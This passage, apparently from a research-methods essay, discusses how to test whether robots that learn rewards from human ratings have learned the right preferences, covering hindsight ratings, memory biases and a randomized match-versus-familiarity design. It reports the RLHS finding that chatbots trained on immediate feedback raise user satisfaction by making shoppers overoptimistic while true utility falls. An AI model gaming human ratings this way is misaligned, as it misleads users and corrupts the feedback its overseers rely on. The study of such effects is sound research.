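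Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, gave raters the goal in the instructions. Eight people rated clips of a simulated arm that reaches for a red target, a simulated one-legged robot that hops, or both. The instructions for the arm listed behaviors from best to worst: staying near the target throughout, reaching it several times, reaching it once and leaving, and never getting close. Participants chose how many rating levels to use and could add a lower level if a clip was worse than anything they had seen.

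Kharyal and colleagues inferred a reward from each person's ratings, trained a new robot on it, and scored that robot by the reward built into the task. Their method did better than an earlier one that learned from the same ratings. For the hopping robot, the average final scores were 1,410 and 724. However, participants often gave different ratings to clips that earned similar built-in rewards. The researchers see this as a sign that human ratings can capture preferences that the built-in reward leaves out. A robot that learned those preferences correctly would get no credit for them, and would lose points wherever they conflicted with the assigned task.

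### Criteria written before the robot arrives

The user can supply the written goal instead. Before Ana meets a robot, she writes down how she wants her dishwasher loaded, and the researchers put the list away. She then teaches her robot, and Ben does the same with his own list and robot. Third-party raters watch recordings of both robots loading the same plates and score each recording against both lists, without knowing who taught which robot. These are invented scores out of 10.

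| Scored against | Ana's robot | Ben's robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's list | 8 | 5 |
| Ben's list | 6 | 7 |

On average, a robot scores ½[(8 − 5) + (7 − 6)] = 2 points higher on its own teacher's list than the other robot does. Pride, politeness and a later change of taste can't explain the difference, because Ana and Ben don't rate anything and wrote their lists before they met the robots. The outsiders now only have to check whether the glasses are at the back, which strangers can agree on, instead of guessing what Ana likes.

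The recordings need to include situations that would reveal a wrong reward. In one scripted sequence for FLEX, a phone lies so close to a laptop that a robot that has learned to avoid only the laptop avoids both. The user is satisfied, and an outsider with a list would be too. The mistake appears only when someone takes the laptop away. Ana's robot might similarly put glasses at the back only because there is usually space there, so the outsiders should also see it load a rack that is already half full at the back.

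A serious objection is that people can't state everything they want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing* makes this point about instructions, which rarely mention all the features that matter. Someone who asks for coffee doesn't think to add that the robot should keep it away from the laptop. Ana may not write "don't scrape the plates" because nobody who loaded her dishwasher ever scraped them. A robot that put everything in the right place but scraped every plate would then get full marks.

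Ana may also list things that don't matter to her. In the same scripted sequence, the user first tells the robot to go near a bowl and later to ignore the bowl. A high score therefore shows only that the robot satisfies the wishes on the list. If the score is low but Ana likes her robot, she may have accommodated to it, or her list may have described what she wanted poorly.

Researchers can test the list before the robot arrives. They could show Ana 20 pairs of photographs of dishwashers that people had loaded and ask which of each pair she prefers. Outsiders who have only her list would then predict her choices. If they get 18 right, the list captures most of what matters to her in those photographs. If they get 11 right, they have done little better than chance, and a robot's score against the list means little. Her choices may also reveal preferences she would not have thought to write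 down.

Photographs won't help with preferences that depend on touch. The newcomers to the ankle exoskeleton found their preferred settings by walking in it, and few could have named a torque beforehand. For such a device, a list written in advance may cover little beyond safety. Even with a dishwasher, using the robot may change what Ana wants, so that what the robot has learned no longer matches her list. Only Ana can say which was right, and her answer may depend on whether she is still using the robot when researchers ask.

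## Hindsight judgments away from the robot

Researchers can also ask Ana to rate the robot after it has gone back to the laboratory. By then she has stopped teaching it, the engineer has left her kitchen, and she knows how the dishes came out. If she still rates the robot highly, that rating seems more trustworthy than one she gave on the day she taught it.

Time has passed, the robot is absent, and Ana now knows how things turned out. These changes usually happen together, but they could remove different kinds of accommodation.

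Participants' excitement about a new robot, or their goodwill after a pleasant afternoon with the engineer, may fade with time. Their skill at using the robot fades less and can last beyond a washout period.

While the robot is away, that skill no longer helps, and Ana remembers what the alternative is like. If she tolerated glasses at the front only because the robot kept putting them there, she may go back to the old arrangement once she loads the machine herself.

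Knowing the outcome corrects false beliefs about results. Ana may have admired how tightly the robot packed the bowls, then found that half of them came out dirty. But she can't tell from the dirty bowls whether the robot learned from her, so she may still believe that it did.

A real change in what she wants, such as a new preference for glasses at the front, can survive all three.

### Shoppers who learned what they had bought

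The best measurement of how outcomes change ratings comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a study of shopping chatbots. It examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. People usually judge an answer before acting on it. Liang and colleagues argue that this rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic.

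The foresight value of a conversation is how good the person expects the result to be, given what she believes when the conversation ends. The hindsight value is how good the result is on average, according to a model of the world that the chatbot's answers have not influenced.

For example, suppose a television is worth 1 to a shopper if it has the resolution she needs and −1 if it does not. A chatbot persuades her that there is a 90% chance it does, so the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the television lacks that resolution, the hindsight value is −1. The chatbot can raise the foresight value by exaggerating, but this does not raise the hindsight value.

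Liang and colleagues therefore trained some chatbots on judgments made after a simulated purchase and its outcome. A larger language model played both the shopper and the judge. One small chatbot trained on immediate judgments reached a satisfaction score of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility to shoppers fell to −0.71. With hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41, but true utility was 0.18.

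They then tested two chatbots on 200 people in 10 shopping scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and saw a list of products whose features were hidden. They could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price before deciding whether to buy. After deciding, they rated the chatbot's service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

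True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate (returns) |
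|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots looked equally good in the first ratings. After shoppers learned the outcome, one chatbot's rating fell by more than a point, while the other's did not change. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility, so a shopper's initial satisfaction was not a reliable sign that they had bought the right thing.

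Hindsight judgments can miss better alternatives, because buyers learn about the product they bought and not about the ones they passed over. In one simulated conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. The customer would find that it met the requirement and have no reason to complain. Ana could likewise be satisfied with how her robot loads because she has never seen the arrangement she would have liked better.

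### What the shopping experiment left out

Because the experimenters assigned the requirements, participants could not get used to a lower resolution and begin to prefer it, or discover that they had never cared about resolution. This made true utility easy to calculate, but it excluded the change in preferences that makes ratings of a trained robot hard to interpret.

The theory behind the method excludes it too. Both the foresight value and the hindsight value use a single, fixed set of preferences. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge sees N steps of what happens afterwards, the error in comparing two systems is at most

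γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest rewards possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. A longer look at the consequences brings the judgment closer to what the person's preferences imply. If a robot changed those preferences before the judging began, the judgment gets closer to the changed ones.

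The experiment also varied information without varying delay. Half of the participants finished the whole session in under five minutes, so they gave their second rating, of "long-term satisfaction", only minutes after the first. This helps isolate the effect of information, but it can't show whether impressions fade.

Both ratings came from the same people, so differences between harsh and generous raters cannot explain the drop. However, a shopper who has just learned that her television is unsuitable can guess why she is being asked to rate again, and this may affect her answer. Being asked twice doesn't seem to lower ratings by itself, since ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot held steady, although more of its customers had received good news. A separate group that rated only after learning the outcome would show whether the first rating influenced the second.

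### Forty-four hours later

In everyday life, people learn how things turned out as time passes, so the effect of delay is confounded with the effect of new information. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has this problem. Its browser extension asked people to rate a chatbot's answers on the spot, and again when they opened an email that seemed to concern the same matter. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

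Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = .045), and 32 of the 40 changes in trust were decreases. None of the other four qualities in the analysis changed significantly. This is weak evidence of a general decline, given so few people and five comparisons.

The interviews suggest several causes for the changes in ratings. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy because of what the chatbot said, then learned that the policy no longer applied. Another, who raised his ratings, had read several papers in the meantime but also credited "more time to sit with it". The repeated questions made a third participant warier of the chatbot's flattery. The follow-up also showed people the original exchange again. The ratings can't be used to separate these influences, and an email on the same topic doesn't prove that people had acted on the advice.

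Published research seems to lack delayed ratings of a robot's learned reward. Hata and colleagues followed blind people using a guide robot over three weeks and found that they increasingly agreed that its descriptions helped them understand their surroundings. But they used the robot again each week, so their exposure to it also increased over time. In Basu's study, drivers returned on a later date to judge recordings of their own driving, but they had not taught a car, and they gave their ratings immediately after riding.

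*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) better separates the effect of the robot's absence from the effect of time. Some autistic children kept a social robot at home while others had to give it up, and the researchers assessed both groups at the same stage. Those who kept it had significantly lower anxiety scores. The robot may have calmed them, or losing it may have upset the others. One child asked where the robot had gone and took about a week to adjust. The 19 children who kept the robot gave it an average usability score of 98 out of 100, but the groups were compared on anxiety, and a child can miss a robot even if its behaviour was wrong for him.

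During that week of adjustment, the robot's absence can add a new bias to hindsight ratings before it removes any existing bias. An owner who has just lost her robot may rate it highly because she misses it, or harshly because she resents having to load the dishwasher again.

### What people remember of an experience

If researchers ask for a later rating without showing the behaviour again, the answer depends on memory. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water by about one degree. The order of the trials varied. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one, although it contained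 all the pain of the shorter one and more.

The milder ending seems to have been responsible. Of the 21 men whose discomfort fell by at least two points on a 14-point scale, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. Psychologists call this pattern the peak-end rule. People judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one.

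A learning robot benefits from this rule because it tends to be at its best when training ends. Suppose an owner would rate four sessions with a learning robot 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four sessions with a fixed robot 4 each. The learning robot's average is lower, at 3.75, but if she remembers each robot by the average of its best and last sessions, the learning robot gets 6 and the fixed one 4. Her remembered score is reasonable for judging the robot's final reward, unless the last session went well by luck, but it is misleading for judging what the robot was like to live with.

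The peak-end rule has a lot of support, but its strength varies. Alaybek and colleagues combined 174 estimates in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (2022) and found a correlation of 0.58 between peaks and endings and later evaluations. The average of the whole experience predicted evaluations about equally well. Since experiences with good peaks and endings tend to be good on average, the correlation alone does not show that people give those moments too much weight.

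Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, collected 131,575 reports of momentary well-being from 1,889 people over about four weeks, then asked them how they had felt over that period. Even after accounting for the average, they found that peaks and endings had a disproportionate influence, though its size depended on the wording of the question. The influence may be smaller for dull experiences, such as loading a dishwasher, than for painful ones, such as holding a hand in cold water. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three national samples in which people's evaluations of a day mostly followed its average and depended little on how it ended.

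*Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021) provides some evidence involving robots. People watched videos about robots and said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give to one of them. They offered 512 yen after a version with a positive peak and ending, and 409 yen after a negative one (p = .039). However, the study measured generosity rather than ratings of the robot's behaviour, and people answered without a long delay after the video.

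The peak-end rule may weaken over time. *Hedonic Evaluation over Short and Long Retention Intervals* (2012) found that peaks and endings shaped evaluations after a short interval but not after a long one, with the change occurring somewhere between three and seven weeks. After the longer interval, people also relied on general knowledge, so an owner might partly be describing what she thinks such robots are like. However, *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* describes an earlier experiment with film clips in which the length of the delay made no difference.

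### Remembering the robot that "learned from you"

People also remember an option more favourably when they think they chose it. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, asked students to choose between pairs of options, such as two cars or two roommates, each with good and bad features. A week later, the experimenters reminded them of their choices, but half of the reminders in the main test were false. The students then tried to remember which features belonged to which option.

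The students' memory bias towards the option they were told they had chosen was 0.50 after false reminders and 0.47 after true ones, where zero means no bias. They also tended to credit that option with good features that had not appeared in either description. Henkel and Mather analysed only the 48 of 61 students who voiced no doubts and could give reasons for the choices they had supposedly made, so the results apply to people who seemed to believe the reminders.

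This bias can appear even when people don't make the choice themselves, which matters because an owner doesn't usually choose her robot's reward directly. Benney and Henkel (2006), in *The role of free choice in memory for past decisions*, assigned some people an option and told them either that it was selected at random or that it suited their personality profile. Their memory favoured the option only when they thought it suited them.

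Telling someone that an option suits their profile is similar to telling them that a robot learned from them. If the bias carries over to robots, an owner who wrongly believes that her robot studied her may remember its good moments as typical and blame its mistakes on something else. A delay before she judges the robot would give the false belief more time to affect her judgment.

Lind, Visentini and colleagues (2017), in *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, reviewed research on how people misremember their choices. They found solid evidence that people attribute features to the wrong option in ways that favour the one they chose, but weaker evidence for other distortions, such as forgetting the chosen option's faults. It is unclear how much the length of the delay matters. One experiment they reviewed compared delays of 30 minutes and two days and found no significant difference in the bias.

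Lind and colleagues distinguish these errors from hindsight bias, which concerns how predictable an outcome seems once people know it. An owner who hears that a glass broke may remember always thinking that the robot gripped too hard. Researchers who have only her later account may conclude that she never liked the robot. A rating recorded on the day prevents this because she can't revise it afterwards.

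Researchers can avoid many memory problems by showing people recordings at the later session and asking them to judge what they see. The recordings should be unlabelled, and researchers should not leave to chance which run comes last.

### Varying delay and information separately

An experimenter can separate the effects of delay and outcome information by controlling when people learn the outcome. In this design, participants spend an afternoon teaching a dishwasher robot in a laboratory kitchen. The researchers then film each robot loading a rack, and the dishes again after the wash. Participants haven't seen any washed dishes yet.

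Everyone later rates a film of their own robot loading the dishwasher. Random assignment determines whether they rate it the same day or eight weeks later, and whether they first see the washed dishes or a neutral film of the same length. Another group takes the robot home for the eight weeks with its learning switched off, then sees the washed dishes and gives a rating. The ratings here are invented, for robots that load neatly but leave the dishes poorly washed.

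| Information before rating | Same day | Eight weeks later, robot gone | Eight weeks later, robot at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral film | 5.5 | 5.1 | Not tested |
| Film of the washed dishes | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

On the same day, seeing the dishes lowers the rating by 1.2 points, which is how much of the endorsement depended on a mistaken idea of the results. Liang and colleagues measured a similar drop by asking the same people twice. Here, different people give the two ratings, so nobody has an earlier answer to defend or correct.

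Among people who see the neutral film, eight weeks away from the robot lowers the rating by 0.4. Fading novelty, mood and politeness may all contribute to the drop. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from the effect of the robot's absence, because the robot is gone for the whole eight weeks.

People with a robot at home gave an average rating of 4.8, which is 0.6 higher than the rating from people who saw the same kind of film after the same delay but had no robot. Continued use therefore sustains some endorsement. The 0.6 difference also includes the effects of eight weeks of practice and of whatever people learned from their own dishes. Anyone who lives with a dishwasher robot will see how the dishes come out, which is why the table has an empty cell.

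Information lowers the rating less after the delay, by 0.9 points instead of 1.2. Some of the enthusiasm based on a wrong guess may already have faded, or people may have become more willing to excuse a robot they remember as theirs. A study that followed one group from the first day to the eighth week, with participants learning the outcome in between, would show only a fall from 5.5 to 4.2 and could not separate the effect of the information from the effect of the delay.

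A lower rating after seeing the outcome doesn't prove that the inferred reward is wrong. The bowls may be dirty because the machine is old, or a glass may have chipped because the gripper is badly made. Participants should also watch a film of the results of a comparison reward running on the same arm and machine, and rate that reward too. If they still rate their own reward higher after eight weeks and with full information, neither a wrong guess about the dishes nor the mood of the day explains the difference.

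Some preferences can't be checked against an outcome. For example, a film can show that a bowl is dirty but not that glasses belong at the back.

### Preferences that outlast the robot

Watching owners load their own dishwashers would capture something that ratings miss. For example, researchers could give half the households a robot that puts glasses at the front and the other half a robot that puts them at the back, regardless of what the owners wanted beforehand. After removing the robots, the researchers could count how many glasses the owners put in each place.

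If everyone returns to their old habits within a week, the owners had only been tolerating the robot's arrangement. If the two groups still differ two months later, the robots have caused a lasting change in habit and perhaps in preference, though people can keep a habit without liking it. Finding this out requires randomly assigning the rewards, because an owner asked two months later whether the robot put her glasses in the right place will say yes whether or not the robot changed her habits.

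An owner who has settled into accommodating her robot is not mistaken about its results, and she has no passing enthusiasm left to fade. Hindsight can reveal endorsement based on a false belief, as it did for the shoppers who returned their purchases. But it doesn't reveal her accommodation, because she judges the robot by preferences she acquired while living with it.

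## One experiment that combines the controls

Researchers can randomly assign the robot that each participant practises with, even though they can't undo the preferences she picks up from it. Half the participants practise with a robot that runs the reward inferred for them, and half with a robot that runs the reward inferred for someone else. If everyone then rates both robots, the ratings can separate the match effect (the robot runs the participant's own inferred reward) from the familiarity effect (she has practised with it).

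The driving experiment by Basu and colleagues comes closest to this design, because people first demonstrated their driving and later rated it without knowing it was theirs. But the cars replayed recordings, and no participant practised with one car before rating all of them.

### From demonstration to rating

With dishwasher robots, the study would have five steps.

1. Before seeing any robot, each participant loads a dishwasher by hand several times while cameras record where everything goes. Everyone uses the same crockery.
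2. The researchers infer a reward from each person's loading and freeze it. No robot learns anything after this.
3. They pair people at random and run both rewards on the same heap of plates, to check that the two robots load it differently.
4. They toss a coin for each pair. Heads, both people practise with their own reward. Tails, each practises with their partner's. Everyone does the same number of loads and hears the same true statement, that the robot learned from someone in the study, who may or may not be them.
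5. Each person watches both robots load a new heap of plates, unlabelled and in random order, and rates each one.

The gap between demonstration and practice gives researchers time to infer the rewards. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 15 people corrected a robot arm, but the two-hour session left too little time to retrain it. Partly for that reason, the researchers retrained the arm on expert data, so participants never worked with a version that had learned from their own corrections.

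*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) describes a check like the one in step 3. It ran different drivers' personalised models in identical scenes and scored how similarly they drove. On one route, two drivers' models scored 0.638 against each other, and a personalised model scored 0.641 against the generic one. On the other route, the figures were 0.672 and 0.689. The models differed, but a passenger might not notice differences of this size. Researchers who re-pair people until every pair differs clearly should say so, because the match effect will then be larger than with randomly chosen partners.

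Assigning pairs to practice groups at random keeps both partners in the same group. If one partner's reward is better overall, that advantage then cancels out in the group's average, as it does in an ordinary swap.

### Two effects from four ratings

The simplest model of the ratings is

rating = base + match effect (if the tested reward is the rater's own) + familiarity effect (if the rater practised with it).

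In this invented example, the base is 4.0, the match effect 0.6 and the familiarity effect 0.9.

| Practised with | Rating of own reward | Rating of partner's reward | Own minus partner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 4.0 + 0.6 + 0.9 = 5.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Partner's reward | 4.0 + 0.6 = 4.6 | 4.0 + 0.9 = 4.9 | −0.3 |

Familiarity favours a person's own reward in the top row and the partner's in the bottom row, so it cancels when the researchers average the two differences:

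match effect = ½[1.5 + (−0.3)] = 0.6.

Half the gap between the differences gives the other effect:

familiarity effect = ½[1.5 − (−0.3)] = 0.9.

People who practised with their partner's robot prefer it to their own by 0.3 points, although their own suits them better. A researcher who studied only these people might conclude that the inferred rewards were wrong.

The more common mistake is to run only the top row, where everyone practises with their own robot. This yields a single difference, 1.5, which is the sum of the match and familiarity effects. Either effect alone could produce that difference if it were 1.5. Because the two effects are aliased, recruiting more people would only measure their sum more precisely. The study by Korkmaz and Bıyık provides even less information, because participants rated only the arm they had corrected themselves.

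Tests that look stricter can have the same weakness. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026), five people chose between pairs of hip-exoskeleton settings 20 times. The researchers then compared the inferred best setting with random ones, without telling participants that the learning phase had ended, and participants chose the inferred setting 90.7% of the time. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) describes a similar unannounced check, in which six people compared the predicted best gait with four random ones. Not announcing the check makes politeness less likely. But the 2026 algorithm increasingly tested settings close to those each person liked, so by the end participants had more practice near the inferred best setting than near a random one.

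The familiarity effect could plausibly be larger than the match effect. In the gait-pattern experiment by Luciani and colleagues, participants rated the third trial 1.43 points more comfortable than the first on a seven-point scale, and 1.85 points more similar to their own way of walking, regardless of which pattern the trial used. These participants were getting used to the machine in general, so the figures don't measure familiarity with one particular pattern, but they show that a few minutes of practice can raise ratings by more than a point.

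### About fifty people

The usual standard for sample size is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, which statisticians call 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false positive. If σ is the standard deviation of people's own-minus-partner's differences and M is the match effect, the required number of people is roughly

n = (2.8 × σ / M)².

With σ = 1.5 and M = 0.6, this gives 7² = 49. Twenty-six pairs, or 52 people, would slightly exceed this number and allow an equal split. The familiarity effect has the same standard error and is larger in this example, so the study would almost certainly detect it.

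The value of 1.5 is an assumption, but some evidence supports it. In *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort* (El Husaini, Maberry and Martin, 2023), 14 people rated each of about ten ankle-exoskeleton settings twice by marking a 100-millimetre line. The difference between a person's two marks for the same setting had a standard deviation of 19 millimetres for comfort and 23 for helpfulness, equivalent to 1.1 and 1.4 points on a seven-point scale.

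People will also differ in how well their inferred reward suits them. If inconsistency contributes a standard deviation of 1.2 and real differences between people contribute 0.9, the total is √(1.2² + 0.9²) = 1.5. If everyone rated each robot twice and the answers were averaged, inconsistency would contribute less, and about 34 people would be enough.

Robot studies are usually smaller. Twelve people corrected the arm in the FLEX experiment, 15 rode in Basu's cars, and 32 painted alongside the adaptive arm that Cuellar and colleagues tested. These studies asked other questions, some of which need fewer people. But an experiment with 12 people would have about a 25% chance of detecting a match effect of 0.6, and one with 32 people would have about a 60% chance. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) cites a survey of user studies at a leading conference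 on human-computer interaction, in which the median sample was 20 people and three quarters of studies had 46 or fewer.

Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 12 people, the measured match effect would have to reach almost a full point to be statistically significant, so every significant result would overstate a true effect of 0.6 by more than half. Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) warn about this problem in *Have I Got the Power?* They checked 68 papers from two conferences, all reporting robot experiments with human participants, and only five reported any power calculation.

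The calculation also depends on the effect size assumed. *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a robot study whose researchers took an effect size from related work, calculated that they needed 27 people, and recruited 32. That is reasonable if the new effect is as large as the old one. If the match effect is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the dishwasher study needs 196 people. A smaller effect than expected can leave a study with too few people to detect it. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) reports that its researchers estimated afterwards that a sample of 25 would clearly support one of their hypotheses only 41% of the time, although their power was 90% for a more pronounced effect.

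### Where the model could fail

The model assumes that the two effects add up. It has three unknowns and the table has four average ratings, which leaves one check: both rows should have the same total. They do, since 5.5 + 4.0 and 4.6 + 4.9 both equal 9.5.

Suppose instead that people need practice to appreciate how well a robot suits them, and that this adds 0.4 to the rating of their own robot when they have practised with it. That rating becomes 5.9, the differences become 1.9 and −0.3, and the calculation gives a match effect of 0.8 and a familiarity effect of 1.1. The top row now adds up to 9.9. But unequal totals don't prove that the estimates are wrong, because people who spent a month with a well-suited robot might be in a better mood and rate both robots 0.2 higher, which would leave the differences unchanged.

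A third group that practises with a generic robot would help to tell these cases apart. Its members have practised with neither of the robots they rate, so the average difference between their ratings of the two robots estimates the match effect directly, without assuming that the match and practice effects are additive.

Random order doesn't remove the bias from unequal carryover between the two test ratings, and a long test makes carryover worse because it becomes practice. Some participants in El Husaini and colleagues' experiment said they noticed a change of settings at first but could no longer feel it by the end of a three-minute walk. The two test loads should therefore be short. Researchers who still suspect carryover can discard the second ratings and compare different people's first ratings, as Jiang and Ding would allow, but they lose the within-person comparison. In *Annie, Are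 You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, seven-point ratings had standard deviations of 1.4 to 1.9 between people. With a standard deviation of 1.6, the dishwasher study would need about 220 participants.

People may practise unequally even when they have the same schedule. Someone whose robot keeps putting glasses in the wrong place may stop paying attention to it or skip sessions. If familiarity adds 0.9 for people who practise with their own robot but only 0.5 for people who practise with their partner's, the two differences are 1.5 and 0.1, and the estimated match effect rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers should supervise a fixed number of loads, test everyone's skill at the end, and collect ratings from people who drop out.

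Everyone hears the same statement in step 4, but people will still form their own beliefs. Luciani's walkers felt that the last pattern was most like their own walk, so many people will probably assume that the robot they practised with is theirs. This belief adds to the familiarity effect, because it depends on which robot they practised with, and the coin decided that. Recognition is more harmful, because if people notice one of their own habits in their robot and add 0.3 out of loyalty, whichever robot they practised with, the match effect comes out at 0.9.

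Asking people whether the robot seemed to learn from them is not enough by itself. Participants in *Annie, Are You Okay?* who got no personalisation of style still rated it 4.72 out of 7, compared with 5.23 for those who did. A moderately high score is therefore normal, so the researchers should compare people's answers about their own robot with their answers about their partner's. They should ask only after the last rating, or ask a separate group, as Aklin and colleagues did with voters' beliefs.

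Finally, the demonstrations must reflect what people wanted before the robot could change it. Corrections to a working robot are a poor source because their timing depends on what people have seen that robot do. Having people load by hand avoids this problem, but they may load in a way that suits human hands and would want something different from a robot arm.

### Better than the partner's reward, but still wrong

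A positive match effect shows only that the reward inferred from a person suits them better than one inferred from someone else. Suppose the right weight for handling plates gently is 3.0 for Ana, but her robot inferred 2.0 and Ben's inferred 0.5. Ana will prefer her own robot even though it is still too rough.

The researchers can find such errors by comparing each inferred reward with small variations of it. After the main ratings, Ana watches her own robot and a version with the gentleness weight raised to 2.5, again unlabelled and in random order. Other comparisons lower that weight or change a different one. If the inferred reward is right, Ana should not prefer any of the variations.

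The variations should be large enough for people to notice, but small enough that the inferred setting doesn't win easily. The exoskeleton users who chose their inferred setting 90.7% of the time did so less often when the random alternative was close to it. *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019) spaced its settings according to users' ability to distinguish neighbouring values. A pilot could do the same by measuring the just noticeable difference, which *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* defines as the smallest difference people can perceive 75% of the time. The variations should be somewhat larger than that.

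If people prefer a variation, the pattern of their choices helps to explain why:

- Suppose 38 of the 52 participants choose the gentler version. The learning method probably underestimates how much people in general care about gentleness, perhaps because they hurry when they load by hand. Basu's passengers similarly tended to want more defensive driving than their own. The designers could then correct every robot in the same direction. *MAVERIC* (2023) describes a car that starts from the user's own driving style and lets the level of aggression vary from there.
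- Suppose the participants split evenly, but each makes the same choice when asked again. The method then errs in different directions for different people, and more demonstrations might help.
- Suppose they split evenly and change their answers when asked again. They may not notice the difference or may not care about it.

Accommodation could also make people prefer a variation, because their tastes may have changed during practice. To check this, one of each person's variations should be a small step towards their partner's reward. If 60% of people who practised with their partner's robot prefer that step, and only 40% of those who practised with their own do, practice explains the 20-percentage-point gap, because the coin toss decided which robot each person practised with.

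Chance is a bigger problem here than in the main comparison. If Ana compares her robot once with each of eight variations that are just as good, the probability that at least one variation wins is 1 − (½)⁸, or 99.6%. Researchers should therefore draw conclusions from all the comparisons together, or repeat any comparison that a variation wins.

Even if no variation wins, the inferred reward may still be worse than its neighbours. In their hip-exoskeleton experiment, Schäfer and colleagues therefore also tested whether any difference in energy use was within 5% either way, and for all but two of the larger timing shifts it was. The dishwasher researchers could decide beforehand that a difference of half a rating point is too small to matter. With 52 people and the same standard deviation of 1.5, the 90% confidence interval extends about 0.35 points on each side of the estimate, so they could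 call two rewards equivalent only if the average ratings differed by less than 0.15.

An inferred reward that passes all these tests is the best among similar rewards, but a very different reward might still be better. The variations also change only the weights on features the robot already has. If none of those features represents scraping, every version may scrape the plates, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

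### On a smaller budget

If the researchers need a smaller experiment, they should first drop the group that practises with a generic robot, since it only checks an assumption. Next, they can limit the variations to the one or two weights they trust least. Cutting these comparisons altogether would save little, because each takes a few minutes with people who are already in the room.

Practice costs much more, especially if researchers install a robot in every kitchen for a month. An afternoon of practice in the laboratory would produce a smaller familiarity effect, but researchers could still separate it from the match effect. An even cheaper design would leave out practice and have everyone meet both robots for the first time at the test. About fifty people would still be enough to estimate the match effect, but only for newcomers, whose preferences may change once they have used a robot.

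Recruiting fewer people is a worse way to save resources, because with 26 participants the chance of detecting a match effect of 0.6 falls to about half. Letting everyone practise with their own robot saves almost nothing, because the other robots need the same arms and hours, and it makes the two effects inseparable again.
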